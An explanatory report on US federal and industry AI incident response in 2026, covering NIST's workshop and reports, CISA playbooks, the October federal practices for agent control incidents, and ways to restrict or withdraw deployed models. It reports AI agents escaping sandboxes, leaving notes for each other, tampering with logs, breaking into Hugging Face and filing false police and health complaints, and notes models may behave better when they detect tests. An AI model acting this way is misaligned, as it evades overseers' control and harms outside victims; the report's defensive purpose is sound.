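One morning session covered attacks against AI systems, with speakers from the security companies Zenity and CrowdStrike and from Amazon Web Services. The other covered misuse and malfunction. In the afternoon, a panel discussed who is responsible for what when an AI agent is involved. One panellist was Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face, which had to deal with that question itself two months later. The participants then split into four groups, two for each kind of incident, to discuss what works and what fails.

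Raunak and Cihon announced two workstreams, one for each of their categories. The first would update cybersecurity incident response practices for attacks on AI, and the second would recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunction.

The first workstream fits naturally in SP 800-61, and Nelson asked the workshop which real incidents would justify new text. He also pointed out two difficulties. The guide is for every organisation's response team and does not assume that defenders use AI. New text would also have to fit with NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, part of which deals with thwarting attacks that use AI. If NIST put advice on AI-driven attacks in both documents, the advice could become inconsistent over time.

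Events over the summer changed the order of the work. The next major product, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, was a set of ten voluntary practices on agents that exceed their limits during training and testing. That is a form of malfunction, so part of the second workstream's subject received federal guidance before the first workstream had updated the standard guide. This was the right priority given the summer's events, but the government's advice for the few companies that train frontier models is now newer than its advice for the many thousands of organisations that use these models and might have one attacked.

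In November NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621. It records what participants said about current practice, existing resources, gaps in preparedness and the division of responsibilities. A responder looking for steps to follow would need a different document. The work that NIST lists for the future includes:

- updating its guidelines for cybersecurity incident response, SP 800-61 among them
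- exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
- monitoring and the collection of evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying how developers, deployers (organisations that put a model to use) and users should coordinate, and who is responsible for what.

The last item, dividing responsibilities between developers and the organizations that use their systems, is the most important. If a hospital's AI assistant starts giving dangerous advice, the hospital can switch it off, but only the developer can find out whether other hospitals have the same fault. Each might reasonably expect the other to act first. Dividing responsibilities before an incident would settle this, but in November 2026 NIST still listed it as work to be done.

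NIST has given no date for the new edition of SP 800-61. Revision 3 came 13 years after revision 2, although NIST could add a supplement on AI much faster than it could rewrite the whole guide. The October practices came out five months after the workshop and less than three months after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that NIST can move quickly under pressure.

The fly-away kits do not appear in the bulletin's list. In a conventional incident, a kit might hold forensic laptops, disk copiers and devices for recording network traffic. What to pack for an AI incident is less obvious, because the evidence is mostly transcripts, system logs and the model itself, which sit on a developer's servers or in a cloud provider's data centre. A large model also needs far more computing power than a team could bring. When outside investigators examined OpenAI's agents in August, they worked at the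 company's offices and depended on the access it gave them. A useful kit might therefore be mostly software for searching transcripts, plus access agreements signed in advance. Any agency that wants such a kit will need developers' cooperation, which would have been hard to start negotiating in July.

### Federal playbooks, company guidance and the AI-ISAC

The White House wants revisions to CISA's 2021 *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks*, which are separate from the 2025 collaboration playbook. They set out how civilian agencies should handle intrusions and software flaws. Unlike most of the documents here, they contain checklists that a team can follow during an incident.

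CISA's playbooks follow the four-phase cycle of SP 800-61 revision 2, which NIST has since replaced. To update them for AI, CISA must also decide whether to keep the old cycle or reorganise the playbooks around revision 3, which leaves the detailed steps to each organisation. NIST's AI edition of SP 800-61 may not appear for a long time, but if CISA revises the playbooks before then, it may have to revise them again.

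In November 2025, Egan and colleagues were still recommending that CISA involve AI companies and experts in the update, so it was not finished then. It is unconfirmed whether CISA has completed it since.

The consultation between officials depends on the same revision, since the White House wanted it written into the playbooks. Suppose an agency uses a model to sort benefit claims, and its security team sees signs of tampering. The security chief knows how to isolate the server. The chief AI officer should know which other services rely on the model, whether staff can sort claims by hand for a week, and which past decisions need checking. The privacy official has to find out whether claimants' data has leaked. If these officials first meet during the incident, they will probably leave the model running longer than they should.

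A duty to consult can also delay the response. An engineer who must reach three officials before disconnecting a server may act too late. The playbooks could avoid this by letting the security team isolate a system first and requiring consultation before anyone restarts it.

Homeland Security has recently acted on its task of guiding private companies. In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) reported on 3 December that CISA had issued guidance after AI-agent intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. The agency urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation, which presumably means that managers approve certain containment steps before an attack so that responders don't have to wait for permission during one. Against an attacker that works at machine speed, this would save more time than most other measures.

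The AI-ISAC is harder to judge. Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) have existed in the United States since the late 1990s, usually one for each industry. Banks, electricity companies and hospitals each have one, which they use to warn one another about attacks. Most are private non-profits run by their members. An AI centre would work across sectors, since a flaw in one popular model could affect banks and hospitals at the same time.

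In July 2026 the White House announced a group with a similar purpose. It would formally bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This meets one of the CNAS report's recommendations, that the centre should include the AI industry as well as the sectors it serves. But members of an analysis centre also expect warnings about attacks under way, and analysts who can tell them what a warning means for their own systems. It is unclear whether the group is meant to replace the AI-ISAC, and the launch of a centre under that name is unconfirmed.

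### Status in December 2026

The table covers the exercises, the playbook and the Action Plan's tasks. "Unconfirmed" means that public evidence does not show whether an item was delivered.

| Task | Responsible body | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse AI security incidents | CISA, through the JCDC | None | Done twice, in June and September 2024 |
| Publish a guide to sharing information about AI incidents | CISA | None | Done, January 2025; voluntary, and covers cybersecurity only |
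| Bring AI into standards and response frameworks | NIST | None | Partial: workshop in May 2026, ten practices in October, IR 8621 in November; the SP 800-61 update is still to come |
| Add AI to response teams' technical capabilities, such as fly-away kits | NIST | None | Unconfirmed; absent from the future work NIST announced in November |
| Revise the federal response playbooks | CISA | None | Unfinished in November 2025; completion unconfirmed |
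| Require security chiefs to consult AI and privacy officials | CISA, then each agency | None | Depends on the revised playbooks; unconfirmed |
| Share information about AI vulnerabilities | Defence, Homeland Security and intelligence departments | 1 November 2025, under the June 2025 order | Partial: the White House announced a group of developers and essential services in July 2026; work inside the departments unconfirmed |
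| Guide companies on AI-specific threats | Homeland Security | None | Under way: CISA guidance on AI-agent intrusions, December 2026 |
| Set up the AI-ISAC | Homeland Security | None | Launch unconfirmed; the July 2026 group overlaps with it |

An executive order of June 2026 added further work on attacks that people carry out with AI, outside the Action Plan.

### Who would turn up

Helping victims of an incident takes more staff than publishing guidance, including people who can work through the night, and CISA has fewer of them than it did. The Department of Homeland Security's September 2025 plan for a government shutdown listed 2,540 CISA staff, down from roughly 3,300 at the start of that year. The department expected to keep 889 of them at work if funding ran out. These figures are more than a year old, and a total headcount doesn't show how many staff could investigate a misbehaving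 model. Still, losing about a quarter of its staff in a few months probably makes it harder for CISA to take on a new kind of incident.

NIST's AI centre has some of the missing expertise. The Wilson Center found that it had published evaluations of several Chinese models, including one with AISI, and judged that this showed a working evaluation function. Staff who can measure a model's capabilities could also try to reproduce what it did in an incident. But their job is testing, and the centre is small. Egan and colleagues wanted Congress and the administration to fund it properly and make it the government's lead on AI risks.

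Coordination has become more complicated since then. In October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA had no visible part in it then or a month later, when experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA has spent years building relationships with those operators, and a power company in trouble is more likely to call people it already knows.

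CISA has been absent from the public discussions but has still worked on AI, co-writing the October practices and issuing the December guidance. A more basic problem is that a developer with an incident could now plausibly call the JCDC, the group announced in July or the Force. EconoTimes reported that on 12 November the Force discussed ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. More reports would help only if operators knew where to send them and the recipients could act on them.

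*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that urged the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, like energy or banking, with CISA as the single lead agency. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services and resources and a standing contact in government. The argument against it is that many of these companies arguably already belong to the information technology sector, which CISA also leads. The designation would add to CISA's duties without adding to its staff, so it would help most if Congress funded more staff at the same time.

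Egan and colleagues made two other recommendations that look stronger after the summer of 2026. One was to hold regular tabletop exercises that include companies and non-profits. CISA's page on its exercise series still lists only the two from 2024, but the text seems to predate the collaboration playbook and may be out of date. An exercise based on the Hugging Face break-in would be easy to write, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have already published most of the material needed.

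They also wanted a permanent process for reviewing incidents and learning from them. The government used to have one for cyberattacks. Officials and private experts on the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major breaches and published their findings, but Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025. When OpenAI's agents escaped 18 months later, the outside investigation took place because OpenAI agreed to it, and OpenAI chose the dates it covered. A government board could have chosen the dates itself. However, the old board had no power to demand evidence, so a revived one would need either new legal authority or a cooperative company.

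## What do the October 2026 federal practices ask of AI developers?

Because no outside review board can investigate, much depends on what developers do themselves. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices that Johnson describes as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes where companies test their models. The practices are voluntary, and ignoring them carries no penalty in itself.

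The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they were thinking especially of unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fitted that description well. The practices "may also apply" to companies that only deploy such agents, but the NSA (2026), in its own announcement, urged every organisation that uses the technology to adopt them. A hospital or bank that buys an agent will probably get more from *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance that the NSA (2026) and Australia's cyber security centre released with others in April.

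The practices fall into five stages: prepare (practices 1 and 2), detect (3 and 4), respond (5 and 6), recover (7) and report (8 to 10). The agencies want developers to consult all ten throughout an incident. This matters most for reporting, because a developer that followed the practices in order would restart its agents before contacting the company those agents had broken into.

### Prepare: controls, severity scores and drills

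Practice 1 covers technical controls, most of them preventive. Developers should run agents on single-use machines, state the limits of the task in the agent's instructions, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted addresses where possible. In case prevention fails, they should build a way to quickly block, contain or end an agent's activity, and write a control policy that sets out their intended response to defined scenarios, with software to enforce the policy automatically. Each developer has to think of the scenarios. For example, OpenAI would have needed to include agents passing notes between sandboxes by June 2026.

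Practice 2 is about people and begins with indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. An indicator is something a monitor or a person can detect, such as a request to an address that isn't on the list. The criteria determine whether the event counts as an incident, and the severity score determines how fast people respond and whom they alert.

The agencies name two factors that affect severity, the actions the agent took and their impact on internal or external systems, but they provide no scale. The document lists "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work. The agencies also say that whether some practices apply may depend on how severe the incident is. Until a shared scale exists, a developer that scores an incident low may also be deciding that it can skip part of the guidance.

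The two factors can rank the same incident differently. An agent that chains together several unknown flaws to leave its sandbox, then touches nothing, has done something alarming but has had no impact. Sending a false tip to the police is technically trivial, but someone outside the company has to deal with it. A scale based only on harm would put the first incident at the bottom. A sensible developer would add a third factor, whether other running copies could do the same thing. The message board that OpenAI's responders found in June would have scored high on that factor, weeks before it led to any harm outside the company.

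Software flaws have had a common severity scale, from 0 to 10, since 2005, and security teams widely use it to decide what to fix first. Control incidents have no common scale, so one company's "severity 2" can't be compared with another's.

Practice 2 also includes drills and simulations covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. Including recovery and reporting is useful because a rehearsal can easily end when someone shuts the system down, before anyone has to contact a victim or decide whether to restart. A drill should produce a list of what failed and who will fix it. The agencies don't specify how often to run drills or provide scenarios, but other organisations have scenarios that developers could use. In one exercise by In-Q-Tel, a data scientist discovers that a deepfake detection tool is biased, just as officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical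 consequences. The scenario involves no intruder, and the team has to decide whom to tell. The security training organisation SANS suggests a harder test in a readiness questionnaire, with two or more serious incidents in the same week, which is roughly what the industry as a whole experienced in July 2026.

Practice 2 also calls for inbound reporting channels, through which outsiders can report a control incident or send information about one. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July to ask about the server address it had found. A mailbox alone is not enough, because whoever reads the message at night has to be able to match an outsider's evidence ("this address connected to us at 03:12") with a particular test run. The gateway from practice 1 would help, since its logs would record which agent had contacted which address. A catalogue of the accounts, keys and automated roles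 that each system uses would also help, and Saul recommends compiling one before an incident. The agencies do not say how quickly a developer should answer.

Finally, the practices ask developers to work with independent external auditors and evaluators. According to Johnson, the auditors would assess the controls and monitoring around agent tests. He also reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI now rely too heavily for this work on a few little-known non-profits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't hire established incident response firms. The critics have a point about forensics, because those firms have decades of practice in preserving evidence and tracing intruders. But the main question in August was why some 700 agents had joined an attack, and few incident response firms have experience with questions like that. A developer could sensibly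 sign up both an incident response firm and a research group like METR or Redwood Research before it needs either.

### Detect: watching the agents and checking the monitors

Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity. Johnson describes a recommendation for outside monitoring tools that check whether a model is accessing tools or privileges it shouldn't have. He adds that security teams have to consider the model, the software harness that connects it to its tools, the machine it runs on and the wider network. Each of these layers can reveal something that the others miss. A network monitor would probably have missed the false police tip, while a monitor reading the agent's transcript could have detected that the agent had invented a witness.

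Somebody has to choose the threshold for an alert. Staff will learn to dismiss alerts if it is too sensitive, and will hear about incidents from the victims if it is too lax. The developer therefore needs a record of how many alerts it received, how many were real, and which incidents it missed and later discovered another way.

Practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. An agent that can alter a monitor's records can hide what it did, and in July some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs. Developers can validate a monitor by staging events, such as a request to a forbidden server, and counting how many it catches. This only measures how well the monitor detects the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to stage.

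Johnson reads the guidance as a warning against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, a practice that METR's president had told Congress was close to standard. Under the narrower passage he quotes, developers should have both humans and AI systems red-team the controls (attack them to test them) before using them, and should use AI systems for this only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. Experts told CyberScoop, Johnson's publication, that a mix of human oversight, technical controls and AI works best. With hundreds of millions of transcripts to read, people will have to limit themselves to reading samples and judging the cases that software has flagged.

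A second area for future work, "SI Red-Teaming for Critical Systems", covers the exception for critical systems. For now, only humans would test the controls around a power grid or a hospital network, and they are slower and will try fewer routes than an agent would. That is a reasonable precaution after agents escaped over the summer, but it means that the systems where a failure would do the most harm get the weakest testing.

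### Respond: keeping evidence and stopping the agents

Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. In a control incident, the evidence is mainly the transcript of what the agent read, wrote and ran, the network logs, the exact model version and the state of the machine the agent used.

Developers have to keep the logs where the agent cannot reach them. The usual method is to copy each entry as it is made to a separate store that allows additions but no changes or deletions, under credentials that no agent holds. SANS asks whether a company that has been attacked could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say that it had found no sign of tampering. The same test works for a developer's logs.

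Logs also have to be usable. In August, CISA advised federal agencies to plan their logging around one question, whether they can use the logs during an attack (Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*). For a frontier developer, the obstacle is the volume of logs, as Anthropic found when it searched its old transcripts.

A developer may want to keep records from tests longer than records of customer use. Anthropic found its January intrusion seven months later, so a company that deleted test transcripts after 90 days would never have known about it. But long retention costs money, and for a model in public use it also means holding private conversations.

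Preserving evidence can also conflict with practice 1. Discarding a machine after one use prevents an agent from leaving notes on it for the next agent, but it also destroys any evidence the agent left there. The developer needs a rule that an alert freezes the machine and copies it before the normal clean-up runs. This is easy to automate in advance, and staff responding to an alert at night could easily forget to do it by hand.

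Practice 6 is to mitigate undesired activity and shut it down. Johnson reports that the agencies encourage developers to write "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or a test offline. The agencies also want executives who have been told the risks to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

That last recommendation could be misread as letting agents run until an executive can be reached. As with the federal playbooks, the remedy is to stop first and consult before restarting. Software or the engineer on call ends the run, and an executive decides whether to suspend the whole project and when to restart it. Stopping a test overnight without good reason is unlikely to do much harm. Stopping a large training run costs more, so the policy should name in advance who can do it.

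The policy also has to specify whether to stop one run, every run of that test, or every copy of the model. To stop every copy, the developer needs to know where they all are, and in July OpenAI overlooked one version for six days. Practice 6 should therefore produce a record of what was running, what the team stopped, when they stopped it, and who authorized it.

### Recover: when may the agents start again?

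Practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume work. OpenAI's restart in early July shows why this should be a separate stage. The team had repaired the damage but hadn't made sure that the agents couldn't get out some other way, and the agents were soon online again.

Verifying a fix is hard because the same agent may behave well on one attempt and badly on the next. If the developer fixes the fault and sees no escape in 100 repeat tests, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 3%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence after *n* clean runs is roughly 3 divided by *n*. With 1,200 agents, about the number that used the message board, a 3% rate would mean 36 escapes. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and even then the result holds only if the reruns resemble real conditions and the model doesn't behave better because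 it recognises a test. It is safer to show that the escape route is closed, for example by removing the network connection, than to show that the agent has stopped looking for it.

The developer still has to decide what standard of proof a fix must meet before work restarts, and who applies that standard. If the team whose project is on hold approves the restart, it has an incentive to find the fix convincing. Anthropic's condition for restoring live internet access, that its monitoring must "reliably" catch the behaviour, still needs a numerical threshold.

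Three weeks before the federal guidance, OpenAI proposed a broader requirement than practice 7, which concerns a restart. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This would apply whether or not anything had gone wrong. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI admits that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, and treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Its early guidelines do cover the investigation of misalignment incidents, so a developer could use one set of documents for both OpenAI's proposal and practice 7.

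### Report: the victim, the government and the public

Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties. At a minimum, a victim needs to know when the agent was active, which addresses and credentials it used, what it read or changed, and whether it has stopped. The victim often has evidence the developer lacks, as Hugging Face did, so each needs to share what it has with the other.

The developer first has to work out who is affected. If an agent copies a supplier's customer file, both the supplier and its customers are affected. The developer might never learn the customers' names, and would have to rely on the supplier to notify the customers.

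The sharpest published criticism also concerns victims. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece for TechRadar, argues that the guidance leaves them "dangerously exposed". Practice 8 and the inbound channels in practice 2 do address victims, but both are tasks for the developer, and victims have no way to enforce them. A company whose systems an agent has entered also needs its own plan, and few plans will have anticipated a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test. SANS says such a plan should cover whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers.

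Practice 9 is to notify government. A developer's plan should name an office and give its phone number, since several federal bodies could plausibly take the call. One route is CISA's general incident form. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA has added more detail to the form, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and that a rule making reporting mandatory for critical infrastructure is awaiting White House review. The catalogue would suit an incident in which an agent steals credentials and moves through a network, but it would be an awkward fit for one in which an agent files a false statement on a working web form. The White House's task force has separately demanded immediate disclosure.

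Practice 10 is to share information publicly. A developer has to weigh speed against completeness, and may have good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired flaw that others could exploit, or the name of a victim that wants to stay anonymous. It should still disclose the type of failure, which it can describe in a short early warning without helping an attacker much.

### A false complaint about rats

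A developer has built practice copies of city government websites to test how well an agent uses them. At 2:10 on a Saturday morning, one copy fails to load. The agent finds the real site and files a false complaint with the health department, saying that a real restaurant has rats.

Nobody told the agent to use the live site, and the test at least implied that it shouldn't. The event is a control incident if the action was "significant", and the developer has to judge whether it was.

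| Practice | What it means here | What the developer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Tell the agent to stay on the practice sites; permit only their addresses | Whether any of its tests really need the open web |
| 2. Readiness | Score the event | Whether one false complaint is "significant", and who gets a call on a Saturday |
| 3. Monitoring | Notice a form going to a live site | What separates this from ordinary browsing |
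| 4. Securing monitors | Stage some false submissions and count the alerts | What catch rate is good enough |
| 5. Evidence | Save the transcript, the text of the complaint and a copy of the machine | How to freeze the machine before the automatic clean-up |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop the run | Whether to stop the other tests that use practice sites |
| 7. Resuming | Block live sites, then check that the block works | Who signs off the restart |
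| 8. Affected parties | Ask the city to withdraw the complaint | Whether to tell the restaurant as well, or leave that to the city |
| 9. Government | The city is a public body and the victim | Whether to tell a federal agency too |
| 10. The public | Describe the failure | Whether to publish now or in a batch with similar cases |

Practice 1 comes closest to solving the problem. If the gateway had used a strict list of permitted addresses, it would have blocked the request, and the developer would have had a near-miss to investigate on Monday.

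If the complaint does get through, the response depends mostly on its severity score. A developer that grades incidents by harm done would give a single web form the lowest grade and turn the alert into a ticket for Monday afternoon, by which time an inspector has already visited the restaurant. A developer that also asks whether the same fault could recur would find that 300 more agents are due to use the practice sites that weekend, stop them all and leave a message on the city's emergency line before breakfast. Both developers have the indicators, criteria and severity scores that practice 2 recommends, so both could say they followed the guidance.

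### Should the practices stay voluntary?

The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, which is the main argument for guidance they can revise quickly. AISI makes a similar argument in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published four days before the federal document. It observes that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI plans to work out best practice with developers rather than impose requirements on them, and this work could later inform formal technical standards. A binding rule written in early 2026 would probably have focused on keeping agents inside the sandbox and missed agents that leave each other notes. Companies may also be more candid about what went wrong as long as their answers can't become evidence of a breach.

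The case against voluntary practices is that a company can drop them when they become inconvenient. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, August 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had crossed danger thresholds. The news came soon after OpenAI said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework. Bilge writes for ControlAI, a campaign group, and a company can close a team and give its work to others, but no outsider could have prevented the change. A developer could likewise adopt the ten practices and later cancel the drills without telling anyone.

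Voluntary guidance also has to reach people who will use it. Three days after the practices appeared, Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who leads the data and cyber practice at Baker McKenzie, wrote in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have well-rehearsed plans for ransomware and stolen data, but not many have updated their playbooks for AI incidents. He suggested starting with an existing framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. His readers are mostly ordinary companies rather than frontier developers, which have had stronger reasons to prepare since July.

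The argument for flexibility is strong for practices 1 to 7, because the right sandbox design or monitoring method may be different in a year. It is much weaker for practice 8. A developer can phone an outside party to report that its agent has been inside their systems, and a 24-hour deadline for doing so wouldn't go out of date when the next model is released.

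## How can a developer restrict or withdraw a model after something goes wrong?

The October practices mostly concern agents under test, and stopping a test inconveniences few people outside the developer. A model already on sale is harder to stop because other companies have built products on it. A sudden shutdown could break a hospital's records assistant or a bank's fraud checks, so a developer needs options that fall between doing nothing and switching the model off for everyone.

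O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out those choices in *Deployment Corrections*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A deployment correction is a change that a developer makes to a model already in use, to deal with a danger that pre-release testing missed. O'Brien and colleagues expected testing to miss some dangers because users invent new ways to run a model, developers keep changing what they have released, and a deceptive model could behave well until testing ends. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. This makes long-running agents practical, and a network of them is soon searching for trade secrets about American computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services.

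### From blocking one user to full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sort corrections into five classes, which a developer can combine. The last two columns show why control of the weights matters.

| Correction | Examples | On the developer's computers | On somebody else's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account; admit only approved customers | The server checks who is asking before it runs the model | The holder decides who may use it |
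| Limit frequency | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of applications built on the model | The server counts requests and refuses the excess | Only the holder's hardware sets a limit |
| Limit capabilities | Filter outputs; shorten the text the model can take in; stop customers from training it further | The developer changes the software around the model, or swaps in a retrained version | The holder can leave out the filters, and the old version still runs |
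| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications; cut off web browsing and other tools | The developer suspends customers who break the terms, and the server withholds the tools | A licence can forbid a use, but the developer can rarely see a breach; the holder supplies the tools |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model from sale; cut the power; delete it | No server answers requests | The copy keeps running |

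The right response depends on how the harm happens. A filter suits requests for pathogen designs, because a single answer may be enough to do the damage. A cap on requests would hardly help in that case, but it can slow a disinformation campaign that needs thousands of outputs. Blocking an account works when a particular user is misusing the model. If the model produces harmful outputs without being misused, every user is exposed, and the developer has to limit what the model can do or take it down.

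Companies had used several of these measures before anyone classified them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a scientific-writing model that made things up, after three days in 2022. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of real responses to AI incidents, includes narrower measures. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. After criticism of how ChatGPT treated users in distress, the company kept it on sale everywhere but changed its answers to questions about personal problems and added reminders to take breaks.

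### When somebody else holds the weights

Corrections work on a hosted model because each request goes to computers that the developer controls. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limited their framework to models that people use through the developer's interface, and described the restrictions as largely unenforceable for open models. They saw the same problem with stolen weights and with models that copy themselves to outside machines, though such self-copying was hypothetical when they wrote.

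A developer that doesn't publish its model's weights may still have shared them with a cloud partner or a large customer that runs the model itself. Blocking accounts on the developer's own service doesn't affect those copies. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require these partners to carry out corrections, and they want developers to keep a record of everyone who has full access.

A leaked model can also weaken the controls on a hosted one. In another of the paper's cases, a company's security is good enough until attackers use a rival's leaked model to write prompts that get past its filters faster than it can patch them. The company considers limiting access to approved customers, but decides that the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts and withdraws the model completely.

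Cloud providers offer a partial remedy because they can cut off a customer that is running a stolen or dangerous open model, which the model's developer cannot do. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of specialised chips, and most of these are in commercial data centres. But the provider first has to know what the customer is running, and tracing an attack to one rented machine may take forensic work. The remedy is weakest against a small model that someone runs on their own hardware.

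O'Brien and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to give outsiders more than superficial access to a model, since researchers who can inspect it may find faults its developer missed. They suggest looking for ways to get those benefits without publishing the weights. A developer that does publish them can release a corrected version later, but users don't have to install it.

### What has to be ready beforehand

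Much of the paper is about preparation, because an improvised shutdown is likely to be late or too broad. O'Brien and colleagues recommend modelling the threats, choosing a trigger for each and writing down the response to it. For biological weapons, the trigger might be evidence that someone has used the model to design a new pathogen. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the current model available only to approved safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem.

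The plan must also specify who may act. Software should decide when a person would be too slow, for example by blocking a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. For other decisions, the paper cites the cord on Toyota's production line, which any worker could pull to stop the line. Amazon has adapted the idea to let customer service agents pull a faulty product from sale. Spreading authority this widely makes false alarms more likely, but waiting for one executive is riskier when the failure is fast. In 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American broker, cost the firm $440 million in under an hour.

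Customers in safety-critical work should also have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and their contracts should require one. The developer should work out in advance which customers to phone first and how much refunds would cost, so that nobody is arguing about refunds during the incident.

The paper's third case shows how hard it is to choose a trigger, because a trigger based on complaints responds slowly when most answers go to other software. A user asks a fictional model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. At first about 15% of all requests get irrelevant answers, but people see only about a tenth of those answers because the rest go straight into other software. The company automatically closes the service to most customers when 3% of responses are marked unsatisfactory.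 If the limit counts complaints as a share of all requests, and everyone who sees a bad answer complains, complaints reach only 1.5% at this stage. They reach 3% an hour later, when about 30% of answers are wrong.

In the same case, approved customers keep their access after the automatic limit trips, so they continue to receive irrelevant answers. An approved list only protects against bad users, so approved customers are still exposed if the model itself malfunctions. When that happens, the safety-critical customers should be the first to move to a fallback. By 5 am the security team has concluded that there has been a hack, but it doesn't yet know that the model is behind it. The shift leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, partly because the cause is still unknown. Once the team has traced the hack to the model, the company won't bring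 back an earlier model until it has checked for the same behaviour. That caution makes sense because an older version may share the fault.

### Reasons to hesitate

A developer that can withdraw a model may be reluctant to, because it loses revenue while the model is down and customers whose products break may switch to a competitor permanently. Service contracts often promise a minimum uptime, so a shutdown could also put the developer in breach. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that these contracts make an exception for emergencies, partly to remove the pressure to restore a dangerous model too early.

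They expected developers to hesitate more over time, as more customers came to depend on models for more sensitive work. A sudden shutdown could seriously harm some of those customers, and even cause deaths, so their objections are not only commercial. This is the best argument for partial corrections. But a partial correction requires the developer to know which users or capabilities are causing the trouble, and early in an incident it often doesn't. A developer in that position can restrict access broadly at first and loosen the restrictions as it learns more. That is safer than starting with a narrow measure that may miss the cause, provided critical customers have an alternative.

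Problems caused by competition are harder to fix with a contract. If one company withdraws a model and its rivals keep selling similar ones, the careful company pays the whole cost and the danger may remain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers warn one another when a fault could affect other models, and pool some of the losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. A pool would need rules to stop companies from claiming for models they had released carelessly.

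### What has been taken up since 2023

The idea has spread further in research than in developers' commitments. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same institute, made deployment corrections one layer of a wider security scheme and stressed that they depend on agreed thresholds and continuous logging.

*Beyond Training* (September 2026) looks at what companies sell. It defines a full off-switch as documented procedures for slowing access when misuse appears, suspending a particular customer, retiring a model version with notice, and terminating the whole platform in a catastrophe. Four vendors partly meet this definition. OpenAI, for example, tells customers by email and on a web page before it retires a model, and gives them time to switch.

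Retiring a model with advance notice is useful practice for an emergency, because the developer learns which customers are slow to switch. But a notice period is only suitable if the old model is safe to run in the meantime. A developer that has just found a dangerous fault may have to cut the notice to minutes, and customers who have planned only for an orderly retirement will not be ready.

*Beyond Training* also describes a routine for changing models. The developer checks the new version, runs it in a sandbox, runs it alongside the live system, and only then releases it, keeping the option to roll back. Companies could assemble this routine from tools they already use to release software. The paper adds that controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or a gateway that handles requests, may be more reliable than controls that depend on the model itself. This matters most when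 the model is what has gone wrong, since an instruction to behave differently works only when the model follows it.

### Two guides for responders

Two guides offer developers and customers more practical advice. In-Q-Tel wrote one in 2024, and NIST listed it among the existing resources at its May workshop. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, presented its main recommendations. The most useful is that every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before it is deployed. The plan covers what to do with the system while investigators look for the cause of a failure.

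A hospital's plan for an AI system that sorts patient messages might send every message to nurses for the first day after a failure, then let the system handle appointment requests but nothing about symptoms. This is much easier to decide in advance, with the head nurse in the room, than after the system has marked a report of chest pain as routine and 400 messages are waiting.

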